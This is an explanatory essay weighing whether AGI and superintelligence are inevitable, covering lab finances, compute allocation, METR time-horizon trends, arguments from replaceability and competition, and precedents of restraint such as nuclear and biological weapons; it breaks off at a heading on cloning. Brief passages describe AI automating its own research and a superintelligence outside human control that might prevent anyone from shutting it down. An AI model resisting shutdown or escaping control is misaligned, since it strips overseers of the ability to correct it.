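# Whether AGI and superintelligence are inevitable, and how AI labs trade revenue against long-term capability

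## The claim, the companies and their budgets

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as competent humans. An AGI could write a company's software, keep its accounts, negotiate with its suppliers and plan its next product, each as well as a person paid to do that job. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every cognitive domain. A chess engine that beats every grandmaster is not superintelligent, because it can only play chess.

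Several companies are trying to build AGI and superintelligence. Their leaders often say that somebody will build AGI whatever any one developer decides, and the companies spend accordingly. Calling AGI inevitable goes further than forecasting that it will probably arrive by some date, because it means that no decision open to anyone would prevent it. Someone can accept the forecast and still reject the claim of inevitability. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that a naive extrapolation leaves less than a year until AI systems can run AI research by themselves, then added that the labs "could choose to stop."

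A narrower version of the claim is that if any one company stopped, its rivals would carry on. Even if this is true of every company, AGI could still be avoided, because the companies might stop together or governments might stop them.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

The best-known measure of progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists on a set of tasks, then runs an AI agent on the same tasks. It fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time the humans needed. The model's time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours, or that it can do everything a person does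 in two hours. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour, and METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) put the doubling time at around seven months. In November 2026 *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements with longer tasks. Frontier models had reached a horizon of several working days, and it was doubling about every 3.6 months, as Faisal reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). AI has advanced quickly in mathematics too. In November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis,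 a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, to 76,000, as Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* (2026).

Models do much worse on ordinary work that a computer cannot grade, which is why few would call them AGI under the definition above. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models, including the leading ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. According to Faisal, METR asked models to design AI evaluations for its own research, and its staff found none of the evaluations good enough to use. The staff did rate Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on that task, though a year earlier they had rated every model clearly below it.

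Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's measure greatly overstates what the models can do. Naam used data that OpenAI and Google had published on AI use inside their own companies to estimate how long a task could be if the model had to succeed 80% of the time. Estimates based on METR's tasks were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Some gap is unsurprising, because METR acknowledges that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work. More seriously, the length of task that models could handle at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. Four months of data from one company is weak evidence, but it bears directly on forecasts.

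On the checkable tasks, the growth trend in AI time horizons is more robust than the estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

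Many forecasts of superintelligence rest on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable successors, which then do the same. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that some experts think such a loop could bring superintelligence as soon as 2027. Labs have gone part of the way. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, as Cotra noted in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). The threshold is progress at twice the fastest pace the company sustained before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as the plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also put the speed-up at roughly twofold. People still direct the work.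 METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's newest models, and thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but was not certain.

### What the money buys

Compute is the computing power that developers need to create and run AI. They measure it in chips, electrical power or money. OpenAI, for example, had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, enough to power about 1.5 million American homes. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts that to the equivalent of roughly 1.7 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit. A typical new one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

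To train a model, a developer runs it on enormous amounts of text and other material while an algorithm adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior, to improve its output. Inference is running the finished model, mostly to serve customers, as when a programmer asks Claude to find a bug.

Research compute is all the computing power a lab uses for experiments, data generation and training, as opposed to serving customers. An experiment might involve training dozens of small models to find the best recipe for one large one. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

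A chip serving customers cannot run experiments at the same time, so AI labs have to trade revenue against long-term capability when they allocate compute. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute for each.

Annualized revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, is easy to misread. Anthropic's was $47 billion in May 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported, and $65 billion some months later. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* converts those figures to monthly revenue of about $3.9 billion and $5.4 billion. Anthropic had not yet earned $47 billion or $65 billion in a year. Those are the totals it would earn if its latest monthly revenue stayed the same for twelve months.

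Gross margin is the share of revenue left after paying the direct cost of serving customers. Before Anthropic published its accounts, the data company PitchBook (2026) estimated Anthropic's gross margin at about 44% for the second quarter of 2026. On that estimate, Anthropic had $44 left from each $100 of revenue to cover research compute and most salaries, among other expenses. A lab can therefore have a healthy gross margin and still lose money.

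### Who builds frontier AI, and who pays

A frontier lab is a company or division that trains the most capable AI models. Five American ones lead in compute.

OpenAI makes ChatGPT and serves around a billion people. Consumers supply most of its revenue, and investors have supplied much of the rest of its budget. Its last valuation before June 2026 was $852 billion. Anthropic makes Claude and sells mainly to other companies. The investment firm InterCapital estimates that businesses supply about 85% of its revenue. Most of that money comes from metered use, as MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) describes. Customers pay by the token, a small chunk of text or other data that the model processes. Anthropic has also sought money from stock market investors, registering shares for sale to the public in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).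 Both companies own very little hardware and rent nearly all their compute from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, and Meta Superintelligence Labs are part of much larger companies. Their parent companies own huge numbers of chips and can fund research from advertising and other established businesses, so neither lab has to raise money from outside investors. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, is the AI arm of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. SpaceX funds it and has also begun to rent out data center capacity to other companies, including SpaceXAI's direct competitors Anthropic and Google.

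| Lab | Compute in December 2025, in millions of H100 equivalents (Epoch AI's median estimate) | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The intervals for Google and Meta are wide because outsiders cannot see how each parent company divides its chips among its lab, cloud customers and other products. The ranking is also a year old, and Anthropic in particular has bought a lot of capacity since.

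The leading Chinese developers include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the AI revenue of China's top six firms at about 10% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue. The Chinese firms' AI revenue comes from consumer apps, paid access to models, projects for companies and government, license fees, and indirectly from cloud services and advertising. Several of these firms publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with enough hardware can download and run. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is the strongest open-weight model on Epoch's measure of hacking skill, and it scores as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier.

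### Why the belief and the budget belong together

If the leaders of a lab believe that somebody will build AGI regardless, they may conclude that holding back would only change who builds it. They then have a reason to build it first if they think they would handle it better than their rivals, or if they want the profits.

Trying to build AGI first costs billions of dollars a quarter. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue was $17 billion and that growth had slowed. After its other costs, the company made an operating loss of $567 million, compared with a profit of $974 million the quarter before. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) also reports $895.4 billion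 of compute commitments in the company's filing. That is about 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, so Anthropic can meet those commitments only if sales keep growing fast or investors make up the difference.

The pursuit of AGI therefore depends on money as well as knowledge, and a shortage of money could prove the claim of inevitability wrong. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that heavy spending on compute had reduced demand for OpenAI's shares. In June Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, which would leave them to borrow or draw on savings. However, an Epoch AI case study of Anthropic in August concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute. One lab's money trouble would not necessarily slow the others either,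 because Epoch AI estimates that frontier labs hold less than half of the world's AI compute, and a cloud provider that loses one customer can look for another.

The belief that AGI is coming also helps labs raise money. Investors who accept it need only decide which company to back, and each lab's spending gives its rivals another reason to think they are in a race. But even if the belief is correct, a lab may run out of cash before AGI arrives, and others may profit instead. The spending can also be sound even if the belief is wrong, provided enough customers pay for the lab's products.

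So anyone who has to judge a lab's plans, whether as a director, official, investor or citizen, needs to answer these questions, roughly in this order:

1. Do the arguments that somebody will build AGI, whatever anyone decides, hold up?
2. Have societies held back other technologies that were valuable and feasible, and does AI resemble them?
3. When does it pay a developer to race, given what the winner gains and what everyone risks?
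4. Could rival companies and governments agree on a slowdown, and could they catch a cheat?
5. How much of its compute does a lab devote to research, and how much to customers?
6. How do labs choose their long-term research, and where does the money for it come from?
7. When should a lab commit itself to buying compute years ahead?
8. Is the spending on capability paying off?
9. Who has the power to hold a lab to its long-term aims when revenue pulls the other way?

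## Testing the arguments that AGI will be built whatever anyone decides

People who call AGI inevitable can mean any of five things:

1. Somebody will build AGI eventually, provided that science continues.
2. Somebody will build AGI by a particular date.
3. No single company or country can prevent AGI.
4. No agreement that companies and governments could realistically reach would prevent AGI.
5. Nobody can call off the effort to build AGI now that it is under way.

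Each claim can also be made about superintelligence, and the answer is sometimes different. Much of the confusion comes from using evidence for one claim to support another. For example, the fact that OpenAI alone cannot prevent AGI is not evidence that AGI will arrive by 2030.

### Eventually, and by when

The standard version of the claim that AGI will eventually be built comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009). His technological completion conjecture is that humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological work effectively ceases. Funding decisions change the order in which capabilities arrive, but as instruments and knowledge improve, even a neglected technology should become easy enough to develop with a tiny effort.

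Bostrom named two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach with any amount of work. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even while other research continued, as would happen under a permanent worldwide ban on AGI. Bostrom also noted that obtaining a capability does not commit anyone to using it.

The conjecture looks strong for AGI. Human brains are physical systems that do all the cognitive work in the definition, so some physical system can do it. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes an objection in the tradition of the philosophers John Searle and Colin McGinn, that genuine intelligence may depend on features that only biology supplies. Most of that objection does not apply, because a machine can count as AGI without understanding anything, as long as it does the work. There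 is no similar proof that superintelligence is possible, because nothing that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every domain has ever existed. The evidence that it is possible is indirect. Machines already far outperform people in single domains such as chess, and transistors are tens of millions of times faster than neurons.

Even if the conjecture is correct, it doesn't imply when AGI will arrive, and restraint that hardly affects whether it arrives eventually can still delay it for a long time. Suppose that in each year without AGI there is a 2% chance that somebody builds it. The chance that it arrives within 50 years is then 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%, and within 200 years it is 98%. If governments halved the yearly chance to 1%, the 200-year figure would fall only to 87%, but the point at which AGI becomes more likely than not would move from the 35th year to the 69th. Many AI researchers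 would now put the yearly chance far above 2%, but the pattern is the same at any constant rate.

The calculation also assumes that the yearly chance never shrinks toward zero. If it started at 2% and halved every year, perhaps because controls kept tightening, the total chance would stay below 4% no matter how many years passed.

Claims about dates are stronger and have a poor record. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, starting from the growth of coal output, predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Karpf's *The myth of technological inevitability* cites a February 2001 magazine cover story that predicted a cloned human within 12 months. Skeptics have extrapolated badly too. Theodore Modis, a critic of the idea that technology grows exponentially without limit, fitted an S-shaped curve to internet adoption in 2005 and expected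 it to level off at around 72%. Fisher and Severini put American internet use at about 92% and still rising.

Fisher and Severini think that anyone who expects AGI soon must prove that nonbiological intelligence is feasible, that the long-run pattern of history will hold, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. That is a fair demand of someone who predicts a date, but too much to ask of someone who says only that AGI will arrive eventually, since slow and irregular progress would also get there. Continued exponential growth is in real doubt. Fisher and Severini cite economists who found that research productivity may be halving about every 13 years, in which case research effort would have to double every 13 years to keep the same pace. AI systems that do research might supply the extra effort. Predicting a date for superintelligence would then require forecasting when AI will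 be able to do the research and how much faster the research will go as a result.

### Too useful not to build

The most common argument for inevitability is that AGI is too useful for everyone to pass up. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an ultraintelligent machine, which people would now call superintelligence, as "the last invention that man need ever make" (quoted by the journalist Garrison Lovely in the newsletter Obsolete). By 1993 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge had added rivalry to the argument. According to Fisher and Severini's summary, Vinge expected people to stop at nothing to be first because they had so much to gain.

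*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) makes the strongest recent version of the argument. Its authors founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. They compare civilization to a stream that reaches the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way. They argue that societies will adopt technologies that bring "quick, overwhelming" economic or military advantages, though not every useful technology. Societies can restrict nuclear power, they write, because coal, gas and hydroelectric plants do nearly the same job at nearly the same price. They see no such substitute for AI that replaces workers entirely, since a cleaner with a better vacuum can still clean only one room at a time, while a factory could make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms.

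Critics can use the comparison with nuclear power, because AGI may have substitutes too. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago proposes AI that assists people instead of replacing them, and expects huge demand for it from workers who want to keep earning. Drago's precedent is renewable energy, which governments subsidized until it could compete with fossil fuels on price. Narrow AI might be another substitute, since a hospital that wants better diagnoses doesn't need a system that can also negotiate contracts.

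Barnett and colleagues are probably right that fully automated businesses would outcompete others in an open market, because a business that still needs people cannot expand as cheaply. But the market would not be open if a government prohibited AGI. In deciding whether to prohibit it, the government would have to weigh AGI's additional benefits over narrower AI against its additional risks.

The argument from usefulness also assumes that whoever builds AGI gets the benefit. A machine that its builders cannot control gives them no advantage over anyone. Lovely points out that Sam Altman of OpenAI and the heads of the other top labs believe AI could cause human extinction. Good's sentence included the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Usefulness therefore explains why many companies and governments want an AGI that obeys them, but not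 why they would build one they expected to lose control of. They might still build an uncontrollable one if they misjudged the danger. That mistake would be worse with superintelligence, which could do more harm and would be harder to correct.

### "Someone else will do it"

On May 25, 2015, Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk about "whether it's possible to stop humanity from developing AI" and answered "almost definitely not". If AI was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would get startup-like pay. Musk replied two hours later, "Probably worth a conversation". OpenAI launched that December. The emails became public through Musk's lawsuit against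 Altman, and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces them.

In his email, Altman gave no reason for thinking that humanity could not stop developing AI, and went straight on to who should build it first. Even if he was right that Google would have gone ahead, the case for starting another lab still depends on how much one lab changes the chance of AGI, when it arrives and how carefully it is built.

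One lab's decision to stop may barely change the chance that AGI is built. In a hypothetical case, five labs work independently, and each has a 30% chance of building AGI within some period. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%. If one lab quits, that falls to 76%. If the other four then hire its researchers and rent its chips, raising each one's chance from 30% to 36%, the overall chance returns to 83%. This is the strongest form of the replaceability argument, and it fits a market in which researchers and cloud capacity move easily between companies.

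A single lab may have more influence over when AGI is built than over whether it is built. Drago lists decisions that sped up AI even though profit alone would not have justified them. Google published its design for the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Donors backed OpenAI without expecting a return. OpenAI then released ChatGPT, although most people there did not believe it would succeed. Drago thinks these choices brought AGI decades closer.

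A delay of decades is hard to establish. Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, suggested a shorter delay in a similar case in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization. Researchers worried about AGI safety developed the technique of training models on human feedback, which also made chatbots far more useful. Dafoe guessed that without those researchers, the market might have produced the technique about two years later. A two-year delay can still matter a great deal to anyone trying to finish a safety test or negotiate a treaty.

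Altman's plan assumed that a new lab would handle AGI more carefully than Google. In September 2017 OpenAI's cofounders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk that they shared his fear of an "AGI dictatorship" under Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, but that the company structure then under negotiation could make Musk the dictator. Any founder can believe their own lab would be more careful, so the reasoning that justified founding OpenAI could justify any number of further labs, and each new one gives the others another reason to hurry.

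The argument that another lab will build whatever one lab declines to build may also fail for superintelligence. It holds for AGI as long as several labs are close together. But if one lab reached AGI well before the rest and used it to automate research, that lab might for a while be the only one able to build superintelligence. Its decision would then determine whether anyone built superintelligence soon.

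### Inventions that several people made at once

The history of invention supports the replaceability argument. In 1922 the social scientists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas asked whether inventions are inevitable, and collected a long list of those that two or more people had made independently. Barnett and colleagues use the same argument. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminum. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain first ran their jet engines about a month apart in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876.

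The usual explanation is that every invention depends on earlier ones, and once those exist, many people can take the next step. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough compute to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that AI breakthroughs seem to happen within a limited period. They cannot come before compute is cheap enough, and are unlikely to come much later, because by then any PhD student can run the experiments.

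All this is good evidence that losing one inventor rarely matters, but we can't learn much from it about prohibition, because nobody was trying to stop Hall, Héroult, Bell or Gray. A list of inventions made twice also leaves out everything people could have invented but did not.

Drago gives some of the missing cases. People in ancient Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but built no carts, although the Maya laid paved roads, one more than sixty miles long. The Greeks made a primitive analog computer in the second century BC, and nobody built anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. In *No True Scotland*, criticalmaas collects similar premodern cases and concludes that technology has more viable paths than people naively assume.

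These examples are evidence against the idea that technologies arrive in one fixed order. They are weaker evidence against the inevitability of AGI, because companies are spending billions of dollars a quarter on AI, and no ancient society invested in carts on that scale. The examples are also consistent with AGI being built eventually, since carts did reach Mexico.

A more important difference between AI and the telephone is that fewer people could take the next step in AI. A frontier lab needs data centers that cost tens of billions of dollars, which only a few companies can afford. Governments that wanted to stop AGI would at least know which companies they had to stop.

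### Competition between groups

A society can know how to make something and still decline to use it, but Dafoe argues that those who decline lose out to competitors. Technology "merely opens the door", he told 80,000 Hours, and "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". He developed this argument as an academic before joining DeepMind. Some scholars once wrote about technology as if it had a will of its own, a view their critics called technological determinism. Later historians studied how people developed particular machines and found rival ideas, dead ends and choices. Dafoe thinks both approaches work at their own scale, as wind explains the ripples on the sea while the Moon explains the tides. From day to day, people choose what to build. Over decades, groups that adopt a more effective technology gain wealth and military power, and the others must copy them or lose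 their resources.

Dafoe's main case is Japan. As he tells it, the Tokugawa shoguns gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make firearms, until the skill disappeared. The policy lasted roughly 200 years. In 1853 Commodore Perry of the US Navy arrived with steamships and cannon and demanded that Japan open to trade. After about 15 years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could about Western industry.

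The case supports the claim that no single country can refuse a decisive technology forever. It is much weaker evidence that no agreement could work, because it took an outside power to end Japan's restraint. If every country able to build AGI joined an agreement, no outside country could do what Perry did, although a member might cheat. Japan was also an island and hard to invade, as Dafoe's interviewer pointed out. Neither the United States nor China has similar protection from the other's AI, so a country that refused AGI alone today could expect to hold out for much less than 200 years. Dafoe himself said that with global coordination, humanity could deploy AI only as far as was safe.

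Barnett and colleagues discuss one technology that the world has given up, human cloning. They argue that cloning would take decades or centuries to bring a real competitive advantage, and that it has been feasible for only about a generation. Drago objects that this makes their theory impossible to refute, because they can always say that a technology nobody developed was not decisive. The objection is fair for past cases, where they can judge importance after the fact, but weaker for AGI, because they have already called it decisive. Still, if cloning does not count, few technologies have ever tested their theory, and the evidence does not justify the confidence of the essay's title. They also concede that societies may be able to delay or regulate a decisive technology. This is a large concession, since a delay could last decades.

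### Falling costs and copies

As AI gets cheaper, more people can build it. If the first AGI cost $10 billion to develop and the cost of matching it halved every year, matching it would cost about $10 million after ten years, which thousands of organizations could afford.

Software also spreads easily. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia told US senators that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle", in a hearing that *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines. His reasons were that developers publish their algorithms widely and that anyone can send AI software around the world at the press of a button. Open-weight models trail closed ones by only six to seven months on Epoch AI's measure of hacking skill, which gives his argument some support.

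So if one lab builds AGI, others will probably have it soon afterward, but this does not mean that any lab will build it. The developers of open-weight models are following much richer companies and learning from their products what is possible. If those companies stopped, the followers would have to fund more of the exploration themselves. A six-month lag behind companies that are still advancing is therefore a poor guide to how soon the followers would reach AGI alone. Costs fall partly because companies keep improving chips and algorithms, so a halt that covered this work would also make costs fall more slowly.

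Over several decades, though, the falling cost of building AGI is the best argument against relying on a permanent ban. Inspectors might have to watch ten companies in the first year and thousands of organizations later, so the agreement would have to become stricter to stay as effective. The problem is less severe for superintelligence if it needs far more compute than AGI, but nobody knows whether it does.

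### From one developer to all of them

The labs might be able to prevent AGI if they all stopped, even if no lab could prevent it by stopping alone. Altman's email, the simultaneous inventions and Japan's experience all concern one party that stops, or might stop, while others continue, so none of them shows that a joint halt would fail.

The labs also rely on the same inputs. Suppose the five labs with a 30% chance each all need advanced chips from a supply that has a 40% chance of being closed to them, and that none can succeed if it closes. If the supply stays open, the chance that at least one lab succeeds is still 83%, so the overall chance is 0.6 × 83%, or 50%. Even a hundred such labs could not raise it above 60%.

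Labs can depend on the same methods as well as the same suppliers. If the 30% reflects doubt about whether current methods can produce AGI at all, labs that use those methods would tend to succeed or fail together, and the chance that any of them succeeds could be close to 30% instead of 83%. One can therefore learn little about whether AGI is inevitable by counting the companies in the race, unless one also knows what could stop all of them at once.

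Some people think it is already too late to stop AGI. Lovely reports that the manifesto of effective accelerationism, a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible, compares progress to a ratchet that "only ever turns in one direction". Dafoe told 80,000 Hours about a milder effect that scholars call technological momentum. Once people have built a system, they find it hard to abandon, as with American cities laid out for cars.

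Labs that have committed hundreds of billions of dollars to compute have a reason to keep using it. But they can use the same chips to serve customers with existing models, so the chips would still have value if the labs stopped pursuing AGI. Stopping might still ruin a company whose investors had put in money expecting AGI. Its shareholders would then fight a halt, but a halt would still be possible.

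The decision to build AGI becomes much harder to reverse once the technology exists. Nobody can recall an open-weight AGI after thousands of people have downloaded it. A superintelligence outside human control might prevent anyone from shutting it down.

### Whether the belief makes itself true

In *On Inevitability*, Borretti (2026) rejects the idea that superintelligence is inevitable but understands why people believe it. In five years, AI went from barely writing a coherent sentence to committing cybercrime on its own. This fast progress makes AGI look close, but it doesn't mean the labs can't be stopped.

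Fisher and Severini suspect that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be mainly because enough powerful competitors believed it was. Each lab already believes it is in a race because of how much the others are spending. Politicians who think a halt is impossible don't try to arrange one, so the labs keep expecting each other to continue.

The Senate hearings of 2023 and 2024 offer some evidence of the political part. According to *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, industry witnesses frequently suggested that AI development was unavoidable, and Senator Richard Blumenthal said of a proposed pause, "I don't think it's going to happen". The study attributes his conclusion to a belief in technological inevitability. But he may have been judging only what Congress would pass, and a transcript cannot show what he would have proposed if the witnesses had spoken differently.

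Other critics ask who gains from the belief. The AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the big technology companies, wrote in 2025 that talk of AGI adds a "veneer of inevitability" to discussions of AI. In its view, such talk keeps investment flowing and gives governments an excuse not to act. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) finds the same effect in a 2024 essay by Altman, in which humanity learns to "melt sand", turns it into chips and ends up with AI. This makes the development of AI sound like a natural process, with no point at which a company chose to continue.

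In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities, describes technology leaders who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep it safe. Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* quotes his warning that people who accept AGI as inevitable stop asking whether anyone should build it.

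The labs benefit from the belief that AGI is inevitable, which is a good reason to check it carefully but does not make it false. Drago makes a more pointed objection to Mechanize, whose essay ends by inviting readers to apply for a job. He writes that people who truly thought their cause inevitable would not need to do anything for it. That doesn't follow, because someone can work to hasten an event they regard as certain, and Barnett and colleagues openly want to hasten full automation. But hastening it only makes sense if people can change the date, and in that case other people can presumably delay it.

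In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe responded to the complaint that talk of inevitability takes away citizens' power to choose. He said that people who want to shape history need an accurate picture of the obstacles, or they will waste their effort where competition cancels it out. That is sound advice for a lab thinking of stopping alone, but it is a weaker argument against a joint halt, which would reduce the competition itself. If fear of rivals keeps the labs racing, a change of mind could slow them down, but several companies and at least two governments would have to change their minds at about the same time.

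## Comparing AI with technologies that were held back

A joint halt to AI would have precedents if societies have held back other technologies that were both valuable and feasible. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argued that such restraint is common and listed about ten fields that people had slowed over worries about safety or ethics. For instance, American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year.

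Grace's research group, AI Impacts, runs the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which collects cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but gave it up because of harm to others. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that the group has investigated and eleven that it has not. One of the three is the vaccine challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly. AI Impacts estimates that forgoing such trials during the COVID-19 pandemic cost between $1 trillion and $10 trillion and led to between 100,000 and a million additional deaths.

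Most of that benefit would have gone to the public, and a vaccine maker could have collected only a small part of it. The case therefore shows that societies give up very valuable things, but not that a company would give up a very large profit. The project's definition also leaves out anyone who stops because they fear being harmed themselves. A lab that expected a superintelligence to kill its own staff would have a selfish reason to stop that the people who blocked vaccine trials didn't have.

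### Five features to compare

Five features help to explain why some technologies are easier to hold back than others:

- **Gain to a defector.** A defector is a country or company that goes ahead while others hold back. The more it stands to gain, the harder restraint is.
- **Visibility.** People are less likely to cheat if others would notice.
- **Suppliers.** If everyone needs the same few suppliers, governments can control the technology through them.
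- **Cost.** Fewer people can afford expensive work, and it is harder to hide.
- **Partial progress.** If half-finished work already earns money, developers can pay for the next step out of the last one.

### Nuclear weapons

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear risks, recounts this history in Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*. A secret study behind Kennedy's warning listed eight countries that might get the bomb by 1973. China and Israel got it by then, and India and South Africa got it later, though South Africa then dismantled its six warheads. The other four, Australia, Germany, Japan and Sweden, never built one.

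Bleek's *When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate?* (2017) counts 31 countries that at least explored a nuclear weapons program. Seventeen of them started a program, and ten acquired weapons they could deliver.

According to Robichaud, most governments weighed the pros and cons of building nuclear weapons and decided against it. The United States and the Soviet Union protected allies that went without them. Exporters restricted sales of nuclear equipment, and inspectors monitored the plants that make enriched uranium and plutonium, at least one of which every bomb needs. Israel also bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear program, as the Belfer Center describes. Partial progress toward a bomb has some value, because a country can legally enrich uranium for power stations and stop just short of a weapon. About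 two dozen countries keep some such capacity as a hedge.

All this restraint came after the first bomb. Physicists discovered fission in 1938, and the United States tested a weapon in 1945. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, some of which cover earlier attempts at control. The physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues to keep fission research secret, with limited or ambiguous success. After the war, the American Baruch Plan would have put all dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it, and one reviewed work attributes this to suspicion that the plan would make American dominance permanent.

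The countries that had the bomb kept building more. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates that they held 12,187 warheads in January 2026. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired a month later.

Nuclear weapons are therefore good evidence that governments can stop a technology from spreading, but not that they can keep it from being built at all. A similar agreement on AI would limit how many countries had AGI, but would not prevent its development.

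### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in April 1972, forbids its members to develop, produce, test or transfer biological weapons. It has no formal system for checking that they comply. By signing, the United States gave up weapons it had already decided it did not want, since President Nixon had ended the American program in 1969.

The Soviet Union signed too, but began a massive expansion of its own program at the same time, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. The historian Milton Leitenberg described 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities in his 2014 testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. Many belonged to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization. Outsiders learned the program's full extent only after two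 senior insiders defected, according to the University of Kent's *Biopreparat*. The first defected in October 1989, more than 17 years after the signing.

The Soviet Union weaponized smallpox even though it already had thousands of nuclear warheads and had little to gain. A small advantage was enough when nobody could see the violation. The problem has not gone away. Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025) reported that the US government said in 2025 that North Korea has an offensive biological weapons program.

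### Cloning and gene-edited babies

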